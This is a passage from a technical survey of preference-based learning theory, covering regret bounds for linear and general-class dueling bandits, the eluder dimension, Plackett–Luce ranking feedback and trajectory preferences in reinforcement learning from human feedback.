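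A rough calculation gives the same rate. Let every weight be +s or −s, with the signs unknown. The best option has entries of size 1/√d with matching signs, and each wrong sign lowers the reward by 2s/√d. The squared length of each comparison is at most 4, spread across d features, so after T rounds the evidence about a typical sign is of order s²T/d. If s = √(d/T), this evidence is too weak to determine the signs, and the learner gets a constant fraction of them wrong. It then loses about d · s/√d = d/√T per round, or d√T in total. The weight vector has length d/√T, which must not exceed B, which is why T must be at least of order d²/B².

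When each round offers only a small number n of options, a second algorithm by Bengs and colleagues improves the rate to order √(dT log n), up to powers of log T. With d = 100 and n = 32, the factor in front of √T falls from 100 to about 19. This is consistent with the lower bound of Li and colleagues, since covering a d-dimensional ball takes a number of options exponential in d, and log n is then about d. However, the second algorithm learns in stages and uses only part of its data at each stage. Bengs and colleagues left it out of their experiments because staged algorithms tend to perform poorly in simulations.

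Counting only the regret of the better option shown, known as weak regret, doesn't help in the worst case. Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound on weak regret of order √(dT) when features lie in the unit ball, and of order d√T when each feature can separately range from −1 to 1. Weak regret can stay constant with a finite set of options, but the constant depends on the gaps between them. In the linear problem, the options change with the context and the gaps can be arbitrarily small.

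### Algorithms with the same rate can perform very differently

In simulations by Bengs and colleagues with 50 options and ten features, MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random, and CoLSTIM did clearly better. CoLSTIM also took about 7 seconds per run to choose its pairs, while MaxInP took about 160. The comparison is not conclusive, because the original paper on MaxInP did not report its settings and Bengs and colleagues had to choose them.

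Li and colleagues replaced the confidence set with Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws random weights that fit the data and acts as if they were true. Their learner draws two weight vectors independently and shows the best option according to each. A "feel-good" term favours weights that predict a high reward for the best option, which is a form of optimism. The method needs no list of surviving options, so it can handle infinitely many. Its expected regret is also of order d√T. In simulations with 32 options and 2,500 rounds, it had lower regret than both MaxInP and CoLSTIM, even after those two were tuned. It also did well without the feel-good term, although the proof relies on that term. Li and colleagues suggest that the randomness of the two draws may provide enough exploration in such problems.

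Three papers from 2026 extend the linear theory to corrupted feedback, delayed feedback and a baseline constraint. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) obtains regret of order d(√T + C + D) when an adversary can flip up to C outcomes and D measures the delays. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that multiplies d√T by M/ρ, where ρ is the probability that an answer arrives within M rounds. Deb and colleagues (2026) require the better of the two options shown, summed over rounds, to be nearly as good as a trusted baseline, which adds a regret term that does not grow with T.

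### From linear rewards to any class

Now suppose the class contains N candidate rewards of any form. A query z consists of a context and two options, and Δ_r(z) is the difference in reward that candidate r predicts between the options. The learner can still compare candidates by likelihood, even without features or an ellipsoid.

For each false candidate, define a likelihood ratio as the probability it assigns to all the outcomes so far divided by the probability the true reward assigns to them. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected value never exceeds 1 because the outcomes follow the true reward. By Ville's inequality, the ratio has probability at most δ/N of ever reaching N/δ. Summing over all candidates shows that the probability of any ratio ever reaching N/δ is at most δ. The learner can therefore use as its confidence set every candidate whose log-likelihood is within log(N/δ)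 of the highest, and with probability at least 1 − δ this set always contains the true reward. For infinite classes, Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace N with a covering number and use larger constants.

A candidate that fits the outcomes this well must also have predicted nearly the right gaps on past queries. Up to constants, every candidate r in the confidence set satisfies

Σ_s (Δ_r(z_s) − Δ_{r*}(z_s))² ≤ β², with β of order κ √log(N/δ),

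where r* is the true reward. This is the step at which log N enters.

To choose a pair, Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a rule that works for any class. Let r̂ be the best-fitting candidate, and let ω(a, b) be the largest disagreement between any two candidates in the confidence set about the gap between a and b. The learner shows the pair that maximises

r̂(a) + r̂(b) + ω(a, b).

The first two terms favour options with high estimated rewards, and the third favours comparisons whose outcome would help distinguish the candidates. Showing the same option twice gets no bonus, because ω(a, a) = 0.

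The proof that this rule limits regret is short. The chosen pair (a, b) scores at least as high as the pair (a*, b), so

r̂(a*) + ω(a*, b) ≤ r̂(a) + ω(a, b).

The true reward is in the confidence set, so the true gap between a* and b is at most r̂(a*) − r̂(b) + ω(a*, b). By the inequality above, this is at most r̂(a) − r̂(b) + ω(a, b). Swapping the roles of a and b shows that the true gap between a* and a is at most r̂(b) − r̂(a) + ω(a, b). Adding the two bounds cancels the estimated rewards and leaves 2ω(a, b). The two-option regret of the round is half the sum of the gaps, so it is at most ω(a, b).

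Zhang and colleagues first choose the greedy option according to r̂ and then an optimistic opponent, and they also obtain a bound in terms of errors on the pair shown. In either case, the only remaining step is to bound the sum of the uncertainties, which we did with the determinant in the linear problem and can do with the eluder dimension for a general class.

### Two definitions of the eluder dimension

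Russo and Van Roy's definition of 2013 counts queries. Fix a scale ε. A query z is independent of earlier queries z₁, …, z_k if the class contains two candidates r and r′ that nearly agree on the past but not on z:

Σ_i (Δ_r(z_i) − Δ_{r′}(z_i))² ≤ ε², but |Δ_r(z) − Δ_{r′}(z)| > ε.

The eluder dimension d_E is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of all earlier ones at the same scale, which may be ε or larger. Some papers, such as *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (2022), require one of the two candidates to be the true function.

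This definition limits how often the learner can be very uncertain. Consider only the rounds in which two candidates r and r′ in the confidence set disagree by more than ε about the pair shown, and sort the queries of those rounds into m = 4β²/ε² groups, rounded up. Each query goes into a group whose members it is independent of. If there were no such group, the query would depend on all m of them. The candidates r and r′ would then have a squared disagreement of more than ε² on every group, and of more than 4β² in total. But each of them is within β of the truth on past data, so their total squared disagreement is at most (2β)² = 4β². So a suitable group always exists. Every group is a sequence of independent queries and has at most d_E members. The number of rounds with uncertainty above ε is therefore at most

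(4β²/ε² + 1) · d_E.

Now rank the rounds from most to least uncertain. Ignoring the 1, the k-th largest uncertainty is at most 2β√(d_E/k). Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is less than 2√T, the uncertainties add up to at most about 4β√(d_E T). With the value of β above, regret is of order

κ √(d_E · T · log N).

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents the corresponding result for learners that observe rewards directly.

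More recent papers build the sum of squares into the definition. Zhang and colleagues trace these variants to work on nonlinear bandits and reinforcement learning from 2023 onwards. A typical one measures the uncertainty of a query z_t by

U_t² = max over r, r′ of (Δ_r(z_t) − Δ_{r′}(z_t))² / (λ + Σ_{s<t} (Δ_r(z_s) − Δ_{r′}(z_s))²),

and defines d_E as the largest possible value of Σ_t min(1, U_t²) over all sequences of T queries. The ratio is large when two candidates have agreed so far and disagree now. For linear rewards and a suitable λ, U_t is at most the uncertainty w_t, so the elliptical potential lemma immediately gives d_E of order d log T.

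This definition gives the same rate without the sorting argument. For two candidates in the confidence set, the denominator is at most λ + 4β², so ω_t² ≤ (λ + 4β²)U_t². Cauchy–Schwarz then gives Σ ω_t ≤ √(T (λ + 4β²) d_E), apart from at most d_E rounds in which U_t exceeds 1.

The table shows how the two sources of difficulty combine. It omits κ and logarithms of T. The middle column gives a result by Li and colleagues for a learner that knows θ* is one of N given weight vectors.

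| | Linear in d features | Linear in d features, N candidates | Any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation: β² | d | log N | log N |
| Exploration: sum of squared uncertainties | d | d | d_E |
| Regret | d√T | √(d T log N) | √(d_E T log N) |

The estimation and exploration factors look identical in the first column but differ in the middle one. Knowing that θ* is one of N vectors makes estimation easier when log N is smaller than d, but the bound still accounts for exploration in d directions.

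### One good option among K

In some classes, such as the earlier example of a single good answer among 1,000, estimation is easy but exploration is extremely hard. With K options, candidate i gives reward 1 to option i and 0 to all others, so log N = log K.

The eluder dimension is about K. Comparing options 1 through K − 2 with option K, in order, gives K − 2 independent queries in a row. Before option i is compared with option K, candidates i and i + 1 have both predicted a tie in every earlier comparison. For the new comparison, candidate i predicts a gap of 1 and candidate i + 1 predicts another tie. This pattern is standard in learning theory. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the star number of a class as, roughly, the number of "singletons" it contains, which are functions that each differ from a base function at a single point.

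The upper bound is thus of order √(K T log K), up to κ, and no algorithm can do much better. Suppose the good option is equally likely to be any of the K. Until the learner shows it, every outcome is a fair coin toss, so the learner learns nothing about which untried option is good. After K/4 rounds the learner has shown at most K/2 options, so with probability at least one half it has not yet shown the good one. Expected regret over those rounds is therefore at least K/8. With K = 1,000, expected regret is at least 125 after 250 rounds, half that of a learner that never finds the good option.

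For longer runs, the hard case gives the good option a reward of √(K/T) instead of 1. Each option then takes about T/K comparisons to test, so testing them all takes the whole run. Regret is therefore of order √(KT), which matches the upper bound except for a factor of √log K. So in this class optimism is nearly the best strategy, and the dependence on K is unavoidable. This argument assumes that the learner aims only to maximize reward, and adding a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy changes the conclusion.

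The example also shows why log N and d_E should be treated separately. A learner that knows nothing about the K rewards could treat them as linear in K features, each marking one option. The linear bound is then of order K√T, or 1,000,000 for K = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000. Knowing that exactly one option is good reduces the bound to about 83,000, and all of this improvement comes from easier estimation, measured by a smaller log N.

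### Which classes have a small eluder dimension?

For linear classes, *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) follows Russo and Van Roy's proof to bound the eluder dimension by about 4.75 · d · log(3 + 12W²F²/ε²) + 1, where W and F bound the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. With d = 10, W = F = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 556. It grows linearly with d and only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

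A generalised linear class applies a fixed increasing function to the weighted sum. Where that function is nearly flat, large differences in the weights barely change the observations, so more queries can count as independent. In this setting, any eluder dimension of Russo and Van Roy's type must grow with κ, according to a lower bound by Bakhtiari and colleagues that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite.

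Kernel methods allow infinitely many features but restrict how strongly the reward can depend on most of them. The logarithm of the determinant is still defined in this setting, and its largest possible value over T queries is, up to a constant, the maximum information gain, γ_T, which takes the place of d log T in the linear problem. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list a bound by Pásztor and colleagues of order γ_T√T, leaving out κ. For very smooth kernels γ_T grows only like a power of log T, but for rough ones it can grow like a power of T, and when it grows faster than √T the bound guarantees nothing.

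Most results for neural networks concern very wide ones. During training, such a network stays so close to its starting point that it behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. In 2025, Verma and colleagues obtained regret of order d̃√T in this regime, again leaving out κ, where d̃ is the effective number of these features. The linear approximation gives little insight into networks that learn new features as they train. Outside this regime, even a single ReLU neuron has an eluder dimension exponential in the dimension of its input, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. A ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so different neurons can all output zero on every past input and still give different outputs on the next.

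### Low regret without a small eluder dimension

A small eluder dimension and a small log N are enough for low regret, but a small eluder dimension is not necessary. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* calls the eluder dimension potentially "overly pessimistic" and gives the single neuron as an example where a different algorithm does better than the exponential bound.

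A change to the single-good-option example shows why. Let K = 1,000,000, number the options in binary, and add a pair of signal options for each of the 20 digits. In each pair, one option has reward 1/2 and the other has reward 0, and the corresponding digit of the good option's number determines which. The better signal option wins 62% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 254 comparisons of each pair are enough to read all 20 digits correctly with probability 99%. After these 5,080 comparisons, the learner can show the good option in every later round. A learner without the signals needs 500,000 rounds to show every option once.

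The eluder dimension is still at least K − 2, because the same sequence of uninformative comparisons exists as before. The optimistic rule of Ben Yahmed and colleagues would not find the shortcut either. An ordinary option might have reward 1, whereas a signal option never has more than 1/2, so the rule never shows a signal option while two or more ordinary options could still be the best, and goes through the million options instead. A sharper analysis of this rule could not remove the dependence on K here, because avoiding it requires a learner that shows options already known not to be the best.

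## Rankings and choices among several options

In the battling bandit problem, which generalises the dueling bandit, the learner shows a person k of the K available options in each round. The person then picks the best one or ranks the top m. Whether showing more options speeds up learning depends mainly on how much of the ranking the person reports.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets. Each option i has a weight θᵢ = e^(r(i)), where r is the hidden reward, and it wins in a set S with probability

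θᵢ / Σ_{j∈S} θⱼ.

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the running example, with rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the weights of A, B and C are 2.72, 1.82 and 1. If the learner shows all three, A wins 49% of the time, B 33% and C 18%.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking as a series of such choices, each picking the best remaining option. The person ranks three answers in the order A, B, C by choosing A from all three, with probability 0.491, and then B from the remaining two, with probability 0.646. The probability of this ranking is the product, 0.317. Under top-m ranking feedback, the learner sees only the first m choices. With k options, it sees just the winner when m = 1 and the full ranking when m = k − 1, because the last place follows from the others.

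Under the model's independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the set. When the winner of the three-answer set is A or B, it is A with probability 0.599, the same as in a direct comparison. The learner can therefore break each result into pairs and keep only pairwise records, a technique called rank-breaking. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove that with winner feedback, after v rounds in which i or j won, i's share of those wins obeys the same Hoeffding bound as it would after v direct comparisons. However, the pairs from a single ranking are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C.

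Independence of irrelevant alternatives can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a person likes two answers equally and the learner adds a near-copy of the second. The model predicts that the first answer's share falls from one half to one third, but a person who regards the second answer and its near-copy as the same would still choose the first answer half the time.

### Why picking a winner from a larger set barely helps

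Saha and Gopalan study how many rounds a learner needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an ε-optimal option, meaning one that beats the best option with probability above 1/2 − ε. With winner feedback, the learner needs on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) rounds, regardless of the set size k. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion about set size for the harder task of ranking all K options.

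A calculation with k tied options shows why. Suppose the learner has to detect a small increase h in one option's reward. The option wins with probability 1/k, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of the winner is about (h²/2)(1/k)(1 − 1/k). The set has k options, so the evidence from one round, added up over all of them, is

(h²/2)(1 − 1/k).

For a pair this is h²/4, and it stays below h²/2 for a set of any size, so a single winner is worth at most two pairwise comparisons. A larger set tests more options but tests each one less thoroughly.

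This argument applies to near-ties. If one of 1,000 options has reward 10 and the rest have reward 0, that option wins any set of ten that includes it more than 99.9% of the time. The learner can find it by showing 100 sets of ten instead of 500 pairs.

### What a ranking of the top m adds

A ranking contains m choices, each of which contributes less than h²/2 of evidence, so the total is less than mh²/2. Saha and Gopalan accordingly prove a lower bound of order (K/(mε²)) ln(1/δ) rounds, and give algorithms that match it up to logarithmic factors.

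The table compares three kinds of feedback at the same accuracy, with K = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The second column evaluates the formula with its unknown constant set to 1, so only the ratios are meaningful. The third column divides the figure for pairs by the relative evidence per round calculated above. That evidence is 1 for a pair, 1.6 for the winner of five and 5.4 for the top four of five.

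| Feedback | Rounds by the formula | Rounds adjusted for evidence | Answers read, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2 (m = 1) | 184,000 | 184,000 | 368,000 |
| Winner of 5 (m = 1) | 184,000 | 115,000 | 576,000 |
| Top 4 of 5 (m = 4) | 46,000 | 34,000 | 170,000 |

By the formula, 46,000 rankings, each made up of four choices, contain as many choices as 184,000 pairwise comparisons. Ranking therefore takes fewer rounds, but the person makes about the same number of decisions. It also takes less reading, because the person reads each answer once and can consider it in up to four choices. Picking only the winner of five requires more reading than comparing pairs.

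### Regret when a whole set counts

Regret must be redefined when the learner shows more than two options at once, and Saha and Gopalan (2019) define two versions in *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback*. Winner-regret is the average gap between the best option and the options shown, which extends two-option regret to larger sets. The learner avoids it only by showing the best option alone. Top-k-regret suits a learner that must always show k different options, such as a drinks company choosing which k varieties to sell. It compares the average weight of the options shown with that of the k best options.

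Saha and Gopalan measure the gaps between options in terms of their weights, which are scaled so that the best option has weight 1. In the running example, B has weight 0.670 and C 0.368. The last column of the table gives an extension of weak regret to larger sets.

| Set shown | Winner-regret | Top-2-regret | Regret of the best option shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.165 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.316 | 0.151 | 0 |
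| B and C | 0.481 | 0.316 | 0.330 |

The lower bounds on winner-regret follow the same pattern as the number of rounds. In the hard case, the best option has weight 1 and all others have weight θ. With winner feedback, regret is at least

(K − 1) · θ/(1 − θ) · ln T

for large T, regardless of k. With a top-m ranking, the bound is m times smaller. If K = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and the best option beats each of the others 60% of the time, then θ = 2/3 and the bound falls from about 27,600 with m = 1 to 6,900 with m = 4. The proof has the same structure as the pairwise lower bound, but each round now provides up to m times as much evidence.

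Saha and Gopalan's algorithm MaxMin-UCB achieves winner-regret of order (K/m) ln T when the gaps are fixed. It breaks rankings into pairs, keeps an optimistic estimate of each pairwise winning probability, and lists the options that could still be the best. When the estimates identify one option as the best with enough confidence, the algorithm shows only that option. Otherwise it shows a set of m + 1 options, built by repeatedly adding the strongest opponent of those already in the set. A larger set would not improve the rate.

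The bound also has terms that do not grow with T, and increasing m does not reduce them. One includes a sum over all pairs of options, of which there are 499,500 when K = 1,000. The bound therefore shows an m-fold saving only over long runs. In simulations with 50 options and sets of 40, regret fell as m increased.

For top-k-regret with a full ranking, the upper and lower bounds are both of order (K − k) ln T/(kΔ), where Δ is the difference in weight between the k-th and (k + 1)-th best options. In the upper bound, the factor 1/k comes from averaging, not from faster learning. The algorithm tests an option it is unsure about by giving it one of the k places, so each test adds only 1/k of that option's gap to the regret.

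### Linear rewards and larger sets

For rewards that are linear in d features, early guarantees got worse as the number of options, k, grew. According to *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025), the error bound for fixed datasets in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) grows like k², and two later bounds grow like k³. This growth was a weakness of the proofs, since a learner could always ignore part of a ranking.

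Lee and colleagues give the first bound in this setting that improves with set size. In each round, their algorithm M-AUPO receives a random context and shows the set of at most k options with the highest average uncertainty under its current estimate. It then updates the estimate from the full ranking, and after T rounds it outputs the policy that is greedy for the final estimate. The bound limits the final suboptimality of this policy, meaning its expected shortfall in reward, and doesn't count the options shown along the way. If every set has k options, the leading term is of order

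d/√(kT),

up to logarithms and powers of B.

The set size enters the proof through the elliptical potential lemma, which limits total squared uncertainty to about d, up to logarithmic factors. Each round's set of k options contributes k times its average squared uncertainty to this total, so the averages sum to at most about d/k over T rounds. The final error depends on the uncertainty of one pair, the best option and the final policy's choice. Because the algorithm shows the set with the highest average uncertainty, this pair's average uncertainty is no higher than that of the set shown. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the pair's uncertainties sum to at most about √(Td/k) over the T rounds. Multiplying by the usual √d factor for estimation and dividing by T gives the bound.

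Going from pairs to sets of eight therefore halves the leading term, or gives the same accuracy in a quarter of the rounds. But the bound has a second term, of order e^(6B)d²/T when the algorithm updates on pairs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this term is larger than the leading one until about 65 million rounds for B = 1, d = 10 and k = 4. If the algorithm updates on whole rankings instead, the second term is k⁴ times as large. The bound is therefore better for rank-breaking (updating on pairs), which also takes less computation.

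An appendix gives a version for cumulative regret, with a bound of order d√(T/k) plus a term that grows logarithmically with T. This version always includes the option currently estimated to be best in the set shown, and its regret counts only the best option shown, so it does not bound winner-regret.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d/(k√T) on final suboptimality, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √k. The lower bound is probably loose, because its proof bounds the evidence from each choice in a ranking by a sum over all options in the set. The options in the proof's hard example are nearly tied, so a tighter calculation replaces this sum with something close to an average. This would raise the lower bound to order d/√(kT), which matches the upper bound up to logarithms and powers of B.

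In simulations with five features and 100 options, accuracy improved as the set size k rose from 2 to 10. With sets of five, the gap after 200 rounds was 0.02 when M-AUPO updated on pairs and 0.04 when it updated on whole rankings, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for random sets of that size. Larger sets also helped on two collections of real questions and answers, where a reward model was used in place of a person.

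### The factors that remain

Ranked feedback divides the leading term in the number of rounds by about m, or by about k for a full ranking. The term still grows linearly with K for unrelated options and with d² for linear rewards. In the question-answering experiments, d was 2,048, so d² was about 4.2 million. Based on the leading term, ranking seven answers instead of comparing two would reduce the required rounds by a factor of only 3.5.

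Even this saving assumes that people rank several options as reliably as they compare two. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that people make the fourth choice in a ranking as carefully as the first. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but place a greater burden on annotators. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) simulates decision-makers who make errors, and finds that larger sets contain closer alternatives, which are easier to rank in the wrong order. It recommends larger sets for reliable decision-makers and small ones for very inconsistent ones.

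There is much less theory for general reward classes. In *Human-in-the-loop* (2022), Chen, Zhong and colleagues extended their work on general classes to comparisons of more than two options. No known 2026 regret bound covers ranked feedback with a general function class, but two papers from March 2026 each cover part of the problem. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* bounds regret under Plackett–Luce rankings, but in terms of the number of actions. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* uses the eluder dimension and covering numbers, but only for binary labels.

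The linear proof suggests a rate of √(d_E T log N/k) for a general class when regret counts only the best option shown. Proving this rate would require an eluder argument that handles several queries at once, because the learner chooses the whole set before seeing any of the ranking.

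## Preferences between whole trajectories

Some tasks take several decisions, and people can judge only the complete result. For example, a rater may compare two finished customer support conversations, in each of which a chatbot handled a request over ten turns. In reinforcement learning, the conversation so far is the state and the chatbot's next reply is the action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, and the horizon H is its number of steps. The transitions, or dynamics, are the probabilities of each next state, which here depend on how users respond.

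In each of T episodes, the learner runs two policies, obtains a trajectory from each, and sees which trajectory the person prefers. It has to learn both what the person prefers and which trajectories a policy produces. An error in either can make a poor policy look good, so regret bounds contain two complexity terms, one for preferences and one for transitions. The transition term disappears if the learner knows the dynamics. It does when a language model writes a single answer, because each action just adds a token to the text.

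### Two confidence sets

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen and Zhong allow general preferences. They assume that a best policy π* wins at least half the time against every other policy. For each of the two policies being compared, they take the probability that π* beats it and subtract one half, and the regret is the sum of these differences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that π* always exists because policies can randomise, and that it is the von Neumann winner. However, this regret is a weak measure when preferences are cyclic. In the three-rater cycle, a policy that always answers A has zero regret, because it wins half the time against π*, the equal mixture of A, B and C.

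Each episode of their algorithm has four steps.

1. Fit the preference function to past comparisons by least squares. The first confidence set contains every candidate whose predictions on past pairs are close to the fitted ones, with a total squared difference of at most order log N_pref, where N_pref is the covering number of the preference class.
2. Fit the transitions in a similar way. Take a target function V that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. Each candidate model predicts the average of V after a given state and action, and the learner compares this prediction with the value of V at the state that followed. The second confidence set contains the models whose predictions are close to those of the best fit.
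3. Keep a policy only if, against every other policy, its estimated probability of winning plus an allowance for uncertainty is at least one half.
4. Among the remaining policies, run the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

Because rewards are hidden, Chen and Zhong use the V on which the candidate models disagree most, instead of the learner's estimate of future reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The uncertainty of a pair of policies is the expected disagreement about the preference between their trajectories, plus the disagreement about transitions at every step of both trajectories.

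The last two steps extend MaxInP from options to policies. By the same argument as for MaxInP, if both confidence sets contain the truth, the regret of each policy shown is at most twice the uncertainty of the pair.

The horizon enters when the proof replaces the true dynamics with the estimated ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of winning by at most the disagreement at that step, and these changes add up along the trajectory. Over T episodes the learner therefore faces T preference queries but 2HT transition queries. Applying the eluder argument to each class gives regret of order

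√(d_trans · H · T · log N_trans) + √(d_pref · T · log N_pref),

up to logarithmic factors, where d_trans and d_pref are the eluder dimensions of the two classes.

In the linear special case, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d_trans known features, and the preference probabilities are a weighted sum of d_pref features. Each logarithm is about as large as the corresponding dimension, so regret is of order d_trans√(HT) + d_pref√T. With ten features of each kind, ten steps per episode and a million episodes, the terms are about 31,600 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chen and Zhong prove a lower bound of order d_trans√T + d_pref√T, whose first term is smaller than the upper bound's by a factor of √H. They conjecture that a finer analysis of the estimation error would lower the upper bound.

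The horizon H can matter far more under the Bradley–Terry model. If each step adds between 0 and 1 to the reward, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the resulting curvature constant as κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is about 22,000 for ten steps. Chen and Zhong's bound on the eluder dimension of such a preference class grows with κ².

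### Reusing algorithms that learn from rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin use an existing reward-based algorithm rather than designing a new one for preferences. They place an interface between the person and the algorithm, and the algorithm queries this interface for the reward of each trajectory.

The interface first runs a random policy to obtain a comparison trajectory τ₀. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks whether all remaining candidate reward functions agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, where ε₀ is a chosen accuracy. If they agree, it returns this difference without asking the person. If not, the person compares τ with τ₀ m times. The interface converts the share of wins into an estimated difference, returns it, and removes the candidates that don't fit this estimate. The algorithm can use these differences in place of rewards because subtracting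 r(τ₀) from every reward does not change which policy is best.

The eluder dimension d_E limits how many trajectories need comparisons. Every remaining candidate is within ε₀/2 of the recorded estimates, measured by the square root of the summed squared errors, so any two candidates are within ε₀ of each other on past trajectories. If two candidates differ by 2ε₀ or more on a new trajectory, that trajectory is independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most d_E times. To keep the total error this small over d_E trajectories, each estimate needs about κ²d_E/ε₀² comparisons, so the total is of order κ²d_E²/ε₀², up to logarithms. The second factor of d_E appears where log N would normally be, because the interface estimates each difference directly by repeating the comparison.

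The existing algorithm must be robust, meaning that it still finds a nearly optimal policy when every reward is slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues show that, for a target accuracy of ε, algorithms for small tables of states and actions tolerate errors of order ε/H. Many algorithms for linear problems tolerate errors that shrink polynomially as d and H grow. Any other algorithm can be made robust, but if it needs C samples, it may tolerate errors only of order 1/C, which greatly increases the number of comparisons needed.

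With a robust algorithm, learning from preferences takes the same number of episodes as learning from rewards. The complexity of the dynamics affects only the number of episodes, while the number of comparisons depends on the eluder dimension of the reward class. More precisely, it depends on the dimension of the class enlarged by adding an unknown constant to every reward. The constant makes little difference for linear rewards, but for general classes the known bound on the dimension of the enlarged class is of order H · d_E^1.5/ε₀. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so it does not bound regret during learning.

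Wang and colleagues prove that the reduction can fail if the learner doesn't know how reward gaps translate into winning probabilities, or if people always choose the better trajectory. Suppose one policy always produces a trajectory with reward r, and another produces rewards of 0 and 1 with equal probability. The first is better if r = 0.6 and worse if r = 0.4. In both cases, people who never make mistakes rank the three trajectories in the same order, so the learner cannot tell from their answers which policy is better. The learner needs noisy choices to estimate the size of the reward gaps.

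For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between two policies. If preferences depend only on the final state, an algorithm that handles arbitrarily changing rewards can learn each policy separately, much as Saha and Gaillard run two copies of a bandit algorithm.

### Faster computation and fewer questions

Step 4 of Chen and Zhong's algorithm searches over pairs of policies, and the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the number of states. Ordinary planning avoids such a search by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. This doesn't work with a bonus for uncertainty about a whole trajectory, because the bonus does not split into a sum over steps.

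Wu and Sun replace the bonus with random noise. Their first algorithm assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d features of the state and action. It estimates the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. The noisy weights still assign a reward to every step, so the learner can plan backwards from the last step. It also adds noise to its value estimates as it plans. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the computation for each episode takes time polynomial in d, H and the number of actions.

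The algorithm compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous episode's policy. Wu and Sun suggest that using two different policies also helps in practice, because two trajectories from a single, nearly deterministic policy may be almost identical. The learner asks the person only if two random draws of the reward weights are expected to disagree by more than ε about the pair. Two-option regret is then of order

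εT√d + d³H^(5/2) · √((κ + B²)T),

plus a term that does not grow with T, and the number of questions is of order d⁴(κ + B²)²/ε². Here B bounds the length of the weight vector.

If ε = T^(−β) for some β between 0 and 1/2, regret grows like T^(1−β) and the number of questions grows like T^(2β). Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which implies that this trade-off is optimal in T. Considering only the powers of T, a million episodes with β = 1/2 give regret of order 1,000 and require on the order of a million questions, while β = 1/4 gives regret of order 31,600 with on the order of 1,000 questions.

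The other factors are too large for the bound to be informative at realistic values of T. With d = H = 10, d³H^(5/2) is about 316,000. After a million episodes, the second regret term alone exceeds 300 million, whereas the worst possible regret is 20 million. Wu and Sun leave improving these factors to future work. The algorithm's main advance is combining sublinear regret with polynomial running time, which they describe as new even for small tables of states and actions.

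Their second algorithm applies Thompson sampling to nonlinear classes. It draws a reward function and a transition model from the posterior, the distribution over candidates given the data. The guarantee bounds Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over problems drawn from a known prior distribution. The bound again has separate terms for transitions and rewards, and each contains an ℓ₁ eluder dimension, which sums absolute disagreements on past queries instead of squared ones and is never larger than the usual dimension.

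### The Bellman eluder dimension

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, also sample from a posterior, but over Q-functions. A Q-function gives the expected total reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It combines rewards and dynamics, so a single complexity measure can cover both.

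The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, by which its value at one step equals the immediate reward plus the expected best value at the next. A candidate f generally violates this equation, and the Bellman residual measures by how much:

g_h(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − r_h(s, a) − E[max_{a′} f_{h+1}(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. If f predicts a total of 5 from some point, but the immediate reward is 1 and f predicts 3 from the next state, the residual is 1. When the learner acts greedily on f, the amount by which f overstates the policy's value is the sum over steps of the expected residual. The learner therefore needs small residuals only on average over the states and actions that its policies reach.

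The Bellman eluder dimension accordingly uses probability distributions over states and actions as queries. At step h, a distribution μ is ε-independent of earlier distributions ν₁, …, ν_n if some candidate has a residual g with

√(Σᵢ (E_{νᵢ}[g])²) ≤ ε, but |E_μ[g]| > ε.

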